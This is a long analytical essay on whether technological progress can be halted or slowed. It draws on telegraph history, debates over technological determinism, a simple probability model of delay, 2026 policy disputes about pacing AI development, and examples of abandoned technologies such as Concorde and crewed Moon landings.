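# Whether technological progress can be halted: the record since the telegraph and what it implies for slowing AI

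## The argument that technology cannot be stopped

Many people believe that nobody can halt technological progress. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), they usually argue that technology has only moved forward since the telegraph and the telephone, that regulation has never stopped it, and that attempts to slow AI must therefore fail. If they are right, campaigns to pause or slow AI are wasted effort, and the main questions left are who builds AI and how everyone else will live with it.

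An electric telegraph sends messages along a wire as pulses of current, which one operator taps out in code and another turns back into words. *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?* (Anderson, 2023) dates the first practical telegraphs, originally meant for signalling to trains, to the 1830s and their widespread commercial use to the 1840s. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, which turned the voice into a varying current so that people could talk across a distance without learning a code.

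Histories of communication often start with the telegraph, usually because, as Czitrom (1982) puts it in *Media and the American Mind*, it "marked the first separation of communication from transportation". Before it, apart from a few line-of-sight signalling systems, a message travelled only as fast as the horse, ship or train that carried it. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) studied the effects of the Atlantic cable, which opened in July 1866 and cut the time news took to cross the ocean from between 7 and 15 days by mail steamship to one day. New York cotton merchants could now use fresh prices to estimate what Liverpool's mills would pay when a cargo arrived. The price gap between the two ports narrowed and average exports rose. Steinwender estimates the gain at 8 percent of the annual export value of American cotton.

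Radio, the computer and the internet followed the telegraph, and in hindsight the sequence looks like progress that never reversed. The telegraph fell out of use only in the late twentieth century, after digital networks had replaced it.

### The argument in four steps

The inevitability argument, set out in order, goes like this:

1. Since the telegraph, technology has not gone backwards. Societies have not lost any important capability that they once had in use.
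2. If one inventor, firm or country declines to build a technology, another goes ahead and builds it.
3. Regulation has at most delayed technologies. It has never stopped one.
4. Therefore nobody can stop AI, or even usefully slow it.

Steps 1 and 3 are historical claims, and in this strict form one clear counterexample would refute either of them. Step 2 is a causal claim, and the argument depends on it most, because without a mechanism the record is only a run of past outcomes that might not continue. Defenders of step 2 point to competition and to simultaneous invention, as when lawyers for Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day.

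The steps above do not establish the conclusion. Step 1 concerns technologies already in use, whereas the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, and a society that never gives up a technology might still decline to build a new one. Step 3 implies that regulation can delay a technology. The claim that we "cannot usefully slow it" therefore also requires the premise that the time gained would be of no use, which depends on what people would do with it. Finally, the inference from "has not" to "cannot" holds only if AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made them hard to stop.

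Some writers use the same history but stop short of step 4. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recalls that when Samuel Morse was about to test his first line, his assistant telegraphed from Baltimore to suggest suspending the trial, because the city's clergy were preaching that messages by sparks must be the devil's work. It concludes that people should distrust fear of a technology as such. It argues that regulating the technology itself is "like regulating the wind", so governments should regulate its effects, as they once regulated access to telegraph and telephone lines but not the wires and switches. Brookings discloses support from Microsoft and AT&T. Part of its case for calm was also that human-like AI was not coming fast, a judgement that is now out of date. Anderson, who compared public hopes and fears about the telegraph with those about AI, likewise concludes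 that encouraging good uses is more likely to produce definite results than prohibition. Both positions leave room for a good deal of law. Unlike the inevitability argument, they hold that people can shape what a technology does even if they cannot prevent it.

### The Mechanize essay

The fullest recent statement of the strong version comes from Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the future course of civilization. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley along the path of least resistance, and reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain who can choose a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water still reaches the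 valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil defend this view with four claims.

The first claim is that the "tech tree is discovered, not forged". Each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. The authors infer that people have little control over the order of inventions, because independent inventors often reach the same result at about the same time and isolated societies converge on the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated farming, street grids, a concept of zero, currency and a hereditary nobility. In a more recent example, the authors estimate that the processing power needed to train a model like GPT-4, the system behind a 2023 version of ChatGPT, first became available around 2020. OpenAI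 trained GPT-4 only two years later.

Their second claim is that humanity does not control its technological trajectory. Nuclear power and human cloning challenge this claim, because people do seem to have held both back. Their answer is that nuclear power had substitutes, other technologies that do nearly the same job at nearly the same cost, while nuclear weapons had none and many countries built them. They treat cloning as an apparent exception that is too recent to count, since even a mature cloning technology would take decades or centuries to give a country an edge, and only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. This leaves a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to whoever adopts it.

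They argue that AI is such a technology, and their third claim is that it will lead to full automation. They compare two ways of cleaning rooms. Giving human cleaners better tools still requires a human in every room, whereas a robot could do the whole job, and a factory can make a thousand robots. They expect systems that do the whole job to win out in nearly every occupation because human effort doesn't limit them, and they expect any nation that abstains to fall far behind. Their fourth claim is that this outcome is desirable, because automation would bring material abundance and medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives.

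Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can delay a technology, and later write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", but they deny that humanity can forgo the technology altogether. Their case against slowing AI therefore rests on the fourth claim, their judgement that delay would do more harm than good. Someone could accept the first three claims, reject the fourth, and consistently campaign for a long delay.

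The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at the company. The company wants to automate all work, so it benefits if potential recruits believe that the work will disappear anyway. That is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The case that restraint is ordinary

Three years earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace (2022) had started from the opposite observation, that the world "barely pursues any technologies" out of all those it could. Most possible machines are worthless, so nobody builds them. Believers in inevitability don't expect worthless machines to appear either, but Grace puts some kinds of AI in the same class. People have no economic incentive to build a system that would probably destroy them, so they would build it only by mistake, and a rival's readiness to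 build it would give them no reason to race.

Grace then lists valuable technologies whose progress or uptake seems drastically slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human genetic modification. The last bears directly on step 2, because many countries have barely pursued it, without any explicit agreement among them, even though Grace thinks it would make them more competitive.

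Grace finds that the economic incentives to develop a technology are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illness killed some 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939.

Grace offers the list as a set of guesses, and most of its entries are cases of slowness. They are stronger evidence against the claim that nobody can usefully slow AI than against the claim that nobody can stop it. Barnett and colleagues could reply that no country stood to gain a quick, overwhelming advantage from a strep vaccine. Penicillin is harder for them to explain, since the gain was enormous and the first step was public, though an eleven-year gap does little to undermine a theory about long-run outcomes. Perhaps the most useful point in Grace's essay is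 the suspicion that people who think about AI treat any delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, when one can ask how much a delay of a given length is worth.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered Mechanize claim by claim in *Technocalvinism*. The title comes from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before a person's birth whether to save or damn them. Drago's complaint is partly moral. He argues that a person who believes the outcome is fixed can help bring it about and feel no blame.

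The historical part of the reply begins with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilizations converged on. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push carts themselves and the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with packs. Drago also argues that societies have deliberately changed the order in which technologies mature. Governments and investors funded renewable energy until it could compete with coal. AI had similar help. Google published the design that today's language models are based on, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and donors funded OpenAI's start as a non-profit without expecting a return.

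These cases show convincingly that timing depends on choices. They are weaker evidence against the claim that technology ends up in the same place whatever people choose, and several are examples of people speeding a technology up. Drago makes a stronger point about how Mechanize's thesis narrows. Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that technologies in general "emerge almost spontaneously" once the prerequisites exist, but end by defending the claim only for those that confer a decisive advantage. If the sole evidence that a neglected technology lacked a decisive advantage is that people neglected it, no case could refute the theory. To avoid this, its defenders would need a way to measure the advantage before knowing whether people adopted the technology.

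Drago is less persuasive in arguing that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not bother to recruit for it. Mechanize's founders believe that somebody will automate the economy, but they could still want to do it themselves, and soon. Drago also has something to sell, since Workshop Labs is building the kind of personal AI systems that the essay recommends as an alternative.

Other critics ask who gains when the public believes in inevitability. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) observes that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, as inevitable. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who declared that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a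 story in which superintelligence is certain to arrive and only the people building it can keep everyone else safe. Such criticism may explain why the belief has spread among AI's proponents, but it does not settle whether the belief is true.

### Terms

"Stopping" a technology can mean stopping its development, deployment or adoption. Wheeled toys from Mexico show that someone there had invented the wheel, but its use for transport did not follow. *Development* is inventing a technology and making it more capable, such as Morse's search in the 1830s for a simpler telegraph. *Deployment* is putting a technology into use outside the laboratory, as the Atlantic cable's operators did when they opened it to messages in 1866. *Adoption* is the spread of a deployed technology among people, firms and countries, as when newspapers and stock traders quickly took up the telegraph.

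Governments can intervene at any of these points. *Halting* a technology means stopping its development or use for as long as the restriction lasts, as American regulators did with human trials of strep A vaccines. *Delaying* it means making it arrive or spread later than it otherwise would, as safety trials do with every new vaccine. *Confining* it means allowing it only for certain users, places or purposes. Early nineteenth-century Britain, for instance, let its own factories use industrial machinery but banned its export.

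*Reversal* is the loss or abandonment of a capability once in use, without a better replacement. Drago's example is Roman concrete, which builders could not make for nearly two thousand years. The retirement of the telegraph does not count, because something better replaced it. *Restraint* is the broadest of these terms and covers any decision not to build or use a technology that was feasible and attractive to someone, such as the worldwide refusal to clone human beings.

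Step 3 is harder to refute than it seems. Its defenders can say in hindsight that every lapsed ban "at most delayed" the technology, so only a ban that never ends could prove them wrong.

### The argument in the politics of 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

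In January Amodei had presented slowing AI as close to impossible, but by September he was proposing ways to do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The two essays do not flatly contradict each other, since he still expected progress to "seem fast" after the slowdown. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who backed the call.

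President Donald Trump turned the proposal down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described a similar worry among Republicans that regulation could let China win. Trump used the competitive half of step 2 to argue that a slowdown was unwise. He never claimed that the United States was unable to slow down, and he allowed that "we can put guardrails". He dismissed the dangers as "things that won't happen". If a government refuses to slow down because its rival might continue, it also makes step 2 truer for that rival.

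Critics also questioned the motives of those who want to slow AI. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic", since they faced large liabilities if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele read Amodei's essay as a sales pitch ahead of Anthropic's expected share offering. So both those who call AI unstoppable and those who want to slow it have money at stake.

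Geo News reported that no leading AI firm was willing to risk slowing down alone. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026), thought that slowing the frontier "ought not to be too hard", because only about half a dozen companies have the resources to advance it. The two views are compatible, because Walsh was talking about firms slowing down together.

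In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices" of those who build it and the societies that govern it, and proposed principles for legislation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit as one of these principles, meant to keep AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

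## What "inevitable" can mean

People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of five claims:

1. *Arrival*: someone will eventually obtain the capability.
2. *Timing*: it will come at about a certain date, whatever people do.
3. *Form*: it will have a certain design.
4. *Adoption*: every society that could use it will end up using it.
5. *Effects*: it will change society in a certain way.

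Each claim can be true while the next is false. The English mathematician Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, but most of it was not built until 1991, more than 160 years later. Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that engineers could probably have built it with the precision available in Babbage's day, so the state of the art did not determine when it was built.

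Steamboats reached America's eastern waters and the Mississippi within a few years of each other, but boats on the western rivers differed in technical detail from those in the east because the waters differed. The historian Thomas Hughes (1991) concludes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that it is hard to believe in "one best way to do technology" regardless of place.

A technology can take the same form in several countries but be adopted in only some of them. The French introduced interchangeable parts, which let a worker fit any copy of a component to any copy of a product, and the English later did so independently. The economist Robert Heilbroner writes in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that the system took root in neither country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and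 no guild traditions. On the effects of technology, Heilbroner points out that the Soviet Union had much the same industrial base as old-fashioned capitalism but proclaimed itself socialist.

The claim that nobody can stop AI depends on its arrival being inevitable, and the claim that nobody can even delay it depends on its timing being inevitable too. Someone who wants rules about how AI is designed or used can accept that both are inevitable and dispute only the last three claims.

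### The technology completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim about arrival most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technology completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

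The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a catastrophe or a worldwide ban that ended research for good would not disprove it. Funding affects which capabilities come first, but Bostrom finds the conjecture plausible because, as long as research continues on a broad front, better instruments and understanding should eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. Another technology may also supply the same capability. By 1991, for instance, electronic computers had been doing the work of Babbage's engine for decades.

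Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort ever produces it. Or people might continue research in general but never develop a technology that they could have developed. Supporters of a permanent ban on some kind of AI hope for the second outcome, so citing the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute. Bostrom presents the conjecture as a bolder version of the expectation that people will obtain *most* important capabilities, and suggests that anyone who finds the general idea plausible might look for exceptions.

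He also makes no claim about the other four senses of "inevitable". He thinks that if human history were rerun, the industrial revolution might happen at another time and place or not at all, and that people may obtain a capability without ever using it.

Some paraphrases drop the restriction to important basic capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, refers to "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". Sandberg explains that this unrestricted version cannot be strictly true, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while a civilization has finite resources and time. A row of 100 parts, each one of ten kinds, has 10^100 possible arrangements, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build.

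Sandberg calls this complaint uninteresting and restates the conjecture as the claim that an advanced civilization either has every significant capability or could obtain a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. This version is easier to accept, since a society that could work out how to clone people but never did would satisfy it. For the same reason, it supports the inevitability argument less. Sandberg still finds it worrying, because the "somebody" may be one person or a small group, and technological goals have generally become easier to achieve.

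Sandberg also reads the conjecture as a denial of long-run path dependence, the idea that early choices limit what is available later. Most studies of path dependence cover fairly short periods, so they cannot settle whether the conjecture is true. Sandberg's own examples include the helicopter, which Leonardo da Vinci imagined centuries before anyone flew one. These examples cannot settle it either, because they are all ideas that somebody eventually carried out, and a list chosen that way could not contain a counterexample.

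Sandberg still sees good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true, because some future technologies might be able to end civilization. He adds that the order of inventions matters even if they all arrive in the end. If people had developed vaccines before making long sea voyages, they could have avoided the great epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

### A course of its own

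Heilbroner made the stronger claim that productive technologies not only arrive but arrive in a fixed order. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because there is only one main path of advance, and that no society can reach nuclear power without first developing electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Technology advances without great leaps; nobody in 1700, for example, tried to extract power from the atom. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He conceded that this evidence was not proof and that he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

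Heilbroner saw two constraints behind this evidence, knowledge and material skill. To make a steam engine, people had to know something about the properties of steam and be able to cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries then had to adapt their products, which required specialised labour and a large stock of capital.

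These constraints explain well why a technology cannot come early, but they don't show that it must come once people have the knowledge and skill. For example, knowledge and skill did not lead to interchangeable parts, at least in France and England. Heilbroner describes Babbage's calculator as "a machine born too soon", but if Sandberg is right about the precision available at the time, something other than workmanship held it back.

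Heilbroner was more cautious about social effects and settled for what William James called "soft determinism". A technology needs a certain kind of workforce. Craftsmen with hand-mills could work at home at varying hours, whereas a steam-powered factory needed people to turn up on time. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but would not say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

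Heilbroner also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets had released the forces of technical change but the public bodies that might guide it were still rudimentary. If he was right, people lack control over technology because of their institutions, which they can change.

Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist, was gloomier. By *la technique* he meant efficient methods of every kind, in organisation and thought as well as machinery. He believed these methods had come to grow by themselves and were so interdependent that nobody could change one without disturbing many others. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that, in Ellul's view, humans do make choices, but under pressure to choose whatever is most functional.

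In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner discusses determinism alongside what he calls technological drift, in which unintended consequences carry societies along. Under drift, nobody controls the outcome, but it isn't fixed in advance either. Evidence that people failed to foresee or manage an invention therefore does not show that the invention was inevitable.

Few scholars now call themselves determinists. Dafoe recalls that his doctoral department treated the position as a straw man, but it is common outside universities. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts academic opinion with a video lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who presented AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. It also quotes a later essay in which Winner described the popular belief that people "must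 scramble to catch up" with developments that are beyond deliberation.

### Social construction and momentum

The scholars who rejected determinism did so largely because, when they studied inventions in detail, they found people with competing interests and ideas making decisions, and no sign of "technology" as a separate actor. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker turned this into a research method in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*. They ask which social groups attach a meaning to an object, how those meanings differ ("interpretative flexibility"), and how the groups come to regard the matter as settled ("closure").

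Their best-known case is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes how athletic young men used the high-wheeled model of the 1870s to impress women, while women found it dangerous because it caught their skirts and threw them off. People also disagreed about the air-filled tyre. According to the university notes *The Social Construction*, Dunlop promoted it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not care about vibration, and few people liked a tyre that was ugly and hard to engineer. Opinion changed when the tyre proved to make bicycles faster. After about 1898 people took it for granted, along with the diamond-shaped frame.

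This is good evidence that a technology's form is not fixed in advance. It is little evidence about whether a technology will arrive at all, because all the groups were arguing over what a bicycle should be like. A determinist could add that the air tyre won because it was faster, and that its speed depended more on tyres and roads than on anyone's opinion of them. Other critics accept that society shapes technology but think the method leaves out too much of society. *The Social Construction of Technology* (Klein and Kleinman, 2002) draws on political economy and the sociology of organisations to bring social structure back in, so that a study can take account of differences in power and money between groups.

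Hughes looked for a position between the two camps, as The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* explains. His research on the gyrocompass, which finds north without magnetism, shows how a sequence of inventions can look fixed when it isn't. In the nineteenth century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and later installed electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Guns were also gaining range, so an error in the compass reading made shells miss by more. Elmer Sperry and other inventors saw the problem, an arms race provided the money, and several of them had introduced gyrocompasses by the eve of the First World War. In hindsight the gyrocompass was the obvious next step, but only because of earlier decisions about hulls, motors and guns.

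Hughes called the inertia that large systems build up *technological momentum*. In Dafoe's example, once Americans have spread out their houses on the assumption that everyone will drive, it becomes hard to create a dense, walkable city centre. Growing systems also absorb parts of their surroundings. *Momentum* mentions large companies that buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control the unions. So a system that was easy to redirect when it was young may later seem to have been inevitable. This is an argument for trying to influence a technology early.

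### Large scales and small ones

In a typology published in 2015, Dafoe treated determinism as a family of claims, some much easier to accept than others. One is *technological politics*, in which people pursue political goals through design. For example, Paris got its straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. In such cases technology shapes society in ways that somebody chose. Other claims concern momentum and unintended consequences. The claim closest to inevitability concerns long-run patterns, such as growth in the energy that civilizations use and in the speed of transport, which seem to persist whatever particular people want.

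Dafoe noticed that scholars who study a single invention through the people involved usually find choices, while those who compare centuries usually find regularities. He proposes that both are right at their own scale. He argues by analogy that scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss a colleague's claim that the moon raises the water level just because nobody has yet explained how. He suggests that military and economic competition explains the long-run patterns of history.

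Constructivists object that talk of inevitability keeps citizens from imagining a different future. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need a realistic picture of what is possible, or they will waste effort where the pressure against them is strongest. That is fair, but it depends on the large-scale pattern being as binding as it looks.

Some of the regularity in the history of technology may come from describing that history so coarsely. "Transport gets faster" would be true of a world with railways and also of one that went straight from canals to airships. A trend like this can be very reliable without implying that any particular technology, such as AI, had to exist.

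The scales are also less separate than the analogy suggests. In September 1983 Soviet equipment reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had decided otherwise, a nuclear war might have ended the trends that long-run historians describe. Dafoe partly agrees. He said in the same interview that in pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and gave this as a reason for advising the heads of DeepMind. If AI is such a moment, as he believes, the large-scale pattern may be a poor guide to it. In any case, campaigns to slow AI focus on a handful of companies over a few years, and Dafoe's theory leaves the most room for choice at that scale.

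### Why eventual arrival does not make delay futile

A simple model shows how far apart arrival and timing can be. Suppose that a technology has not arrived yet, and that its chance of arriving in the next short interval of Δt years is always hΔt, where h is a constant yearly rate. Let S(t) be the chance that it is still missing after t years. Then S(t + Δt) = S(t)(1 − hΔt), which in the limit gives dS/dt = −hS. Since S(0) = 1, the solution is S(t) = e^(−ht). The chance that the technology has arrived by year t is therefore

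P(t) = 1 − e^(−ht),

and the mean wait, which is the area under S(t), is 1/h years.

Now suppose that h is 0.20 without regulation and that rules cut it to 0.05. Both numbers are only illustrations.

| | h = 0.20 | h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 5 years | 20 years |
| Chance of arrival within 5 years | 63% | 22% |
| Within 10 years | 86% | 39% |
| Within 20 years | 98% | 63% |
| Within 50 years | over 99.9% | 92% |

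The chance approaches 100 percent in both columns, so the technology's eventual arrival is inevitable with or without the rules. But the rules add 15 years to the average wait, which is a long time in a human life. Inevitability alone therefore doesn't show that delay is futile.

Temporary rules can also delay a technology. If they hold the rate at 0.05 for ten years and then lapse, and the rate returns to 0.20, the mean wait is (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.05 + e^(−0.5)/0.20, or about 10.9 years. Developers might catch up quickly once the rules lapse. But even if the technology always arrived that same day when it hadn't arrived already, the mean wait would be 7.9 years, compared with 5 without rules.

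The model makes eventual arrival certain by assuming that h stays constant. If the rate instead began at 0.20 and halved every five years, its total over all future time would be 0.20 × 5/ln 2, or about 1.44, and the chance that the technology ever arrived would be 1 − e^(−1.44), or about 76 percent. The completion conjecture implies that while research continues, the rate for an important capability never falls fast enough to keep this total finite, which is an empirical claim that no formula can settle.

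A constant rate is also unrealistic in the short run. Dafoe points out that key ideas about training neural networks had little impact for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody is likely to find whatever others have missed. The rate for such breakthroughs would be close to zero for years and then rise steeply. Rules made before the rise would delay very little, and later ones would have to be much stronger.

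The single number h also doesn't show who is doing the work. If one country accounts for half of a rate of 0.20 and stops completely, the rate falls only to 0.10 and the mean wait doubles to 10 years, assuming the others don't change their pace in response. The model also treats arrival as a single event, whereas AI improves gradually, and companies can develop a system without deploying it.

Finally, the model leaves out the value of the time gained and the drawback of waiting longer for the benefits. Suppose people are working on a safeguard that arrives independently at a constant rate g. The chance that it comes before the technology is g/(g + h). With g = 0.10, cutting h from 0.20 to 0.05 raises that chance from 33 to 67 percent. But if the rules that slow the technology also cut g to a quarter of its value, the chance stays at 33 percent. Dafoe's example of such a safeguard is the seat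 belt, which someone could have invented before the car existed. He doubts that such opportunities are easy to find, because people would have to identify a feasible invention that others were not already pursuing and then predict its consequences correctly.

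## Whether technology has gone backwards since the telegraph

The claim that technology never goes backwards can refer to the total of what people can do, to single technologies, or to how much people use them. It holds up well for the total. It is false for a few single technologies, and use declines so often that hardly anyone would defend the claim in that sense.

### The total

Nobody can count technological capabilities directly. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) records the use of more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800, but tonnes of steel and numbers of telephones can't be added together. Economists usually use productivity as a proxy.

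Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, reconstructed two measures for 13 rich countries. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, Y/L. Total factor productivity also takes account of the stock of machines and buildings, K:

TFP = Y / (K^0.3 × L^0.7)

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that hours and capital do not explain, and over long periods it is a rough guide to knowledge and organisation. TFP and labour productivity diverge in wartime. If bombing destroys half of a country's capital and nothing else changes, output falls to 0.5^0.3, or about 81 percent, of what it was. Labour productivity drops by about 19 percent although no knowledge has been lost, and TFP stays the same.

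Productivity grew strongly over the whole period, in a big wave from electricity, the internal combustion engine and chemicals and a smaller one from computers, but it also fell several times. Both world wars lowered it in countries where armies fought, and in 1950 Japan and every European country in the sample were below 75 percent of the American level. In the Depression, growth in the United States and Canada was negative for five years. Total factor productivity fell too, because wars and slumps disorganise production as well as destroying equipment.

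The recoveries suggest that the knowledge survived. After the First World War, French and German productivity grew by around 6 percent a year, fast enough to double in twelve years. It could not have grown that fast if the two countries had needed to rediscover how to make steel.

The American Depression is even better evidence for the premise. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) calculates that productivity in the private economy outside farming rose by almost 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, or about 40 percent overall, through a decade of double-digit unemployment. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors. Employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940, and governments built roads, bridges and dams. The comparison runs from one economic peak to another, so the five bad years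 in between do not contradict it. Field used the same method when he first proposed the idea in an earlier paper, *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*.

American manufacturing productivity plummeted between 1941 and 1945, Field writes, as firms switched to products they had little experience making and Japan's conquests cut off 97 percent of America's natural rubber. But Bergeaud and colleagues find that productivity in the American economy as a whole jumped during the war.

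Technology has suffered some serious setbacks since the 1840s, but there is no known case since then of a general loss. The well-known losses are older. Besides Roman concrete, Drago mentions a mechanical computer that the Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Starting at the telegraph excludes such cases, which is reasonable because printed books and factories in dozens of countries now hold copies of most important knowledge. But the premise then rests on about 180 years in which those conditions held, and a large nuclear war might end them.

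### Single technologies

A single technology can disappear for quite different reasons, and its end counts as a reversal only if nothing better took its place.

| Case | Why it ended | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Telegrams | Telephones, email and text messages replaced them | No |
| Copper telephone lines | Digital networks are replacing them | No |
| Supersonic passenger flights | They cost too much | Yes |
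| Crewed Moon landings | Political interest faded | Yes, so far |
| Leaded petrol | Governments banned it | No, but a halt |
| CFCs | Governments agreed to phase them out | No, but a halt |
| Fogbank, a nuclear-weapon material | The makers lost the know-how | Yes, for some years |

Western Union, the main American telegraph company, sent 200 million telegrams in 1929, its busiest year, according to VOA's *The Western Union Telegram Is No More*. In 2005 it sent 20,000. The Seattle Times' *Western Union's message on telegrams* (2006) reported that these cost about $10 each and that most were formal notices from companies. Western Union stopped sending telegrams on 27 January 2006.

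India's state telegram service closed in July 2013 after 163 years. Krishnan (2013), in *End of an era*, puts its peak at 600,000 telegrams a day in 1985, but The Christian Science Monitor's *India bids farewell to state run telegram service after 163 years. Stop* gives 60 million for that year, or about 164,000 a day. By the end the service carried about 5,000 a day, a fall of about 97 percent even from the lower figure.

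Japan had a bigger telegram service than India's, which Krishnan called the world's last major commercial one. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the NTT telephone group was still handling about 3.8 million telegrams a year, twice India's final total. Emergency messages made up 86 percent of NTT's telegrams in the 1960s, when traffic peaked at about 95 million a year, but over 90 percent are now congratulations or condolences. The Japanese use faster means for urgent news and have kept the telegram for weddings and funerals, although NTT's president suggested in 2024 that it was time to discuss ending the service.

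The ordinary telephone line is also being retired. Chronicle.lu's *POST Luxembourg Completes Transition to 100% All-IP Network* (2026) reports that Luxembourg permanently shut its analogue network on 3 July 2026. Britain is due to close its old telephone network on 31 January 2027. With less than 100 days to go, about one million copper-based lines were still in use, 300,000 of them business lines, according to Telecompaper's *Openreach warns one million copper lines still need to migrate to fibre*. A replacement only has to be better on balance, and the digital line is worse in one respect. The old line drew its power from the telephone exchange and kept working in a power cut, whereas a digital one stops working unless the customer has a battery.

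Supersonic travel had no such replacement. Concorde, a British-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and took about three and a half hours from London to New York. The same trip now takes more than twice as long. The historian David Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, recounts that airlines said they could not fly Concorde at a profit even if they got it for nothing, and British Airways and Air France did get it for more or less nothing. In 1973 the United States made the economics worse by banning civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

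Twelve Americans walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so since. The main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union, and once the United States had won, Congress cut the budget and NASA cancelled three further landings. The drawings of the Saturn V rocket survive, but the production lines and suppliers needed to build it are gone. The United States and China are both preparing to land people on the Moon. If either succeeds, the capability will have been missing for more than half a century. Robots have brought back lunar soil in the meantime, so someone interested only in science might deny that anything is missing.

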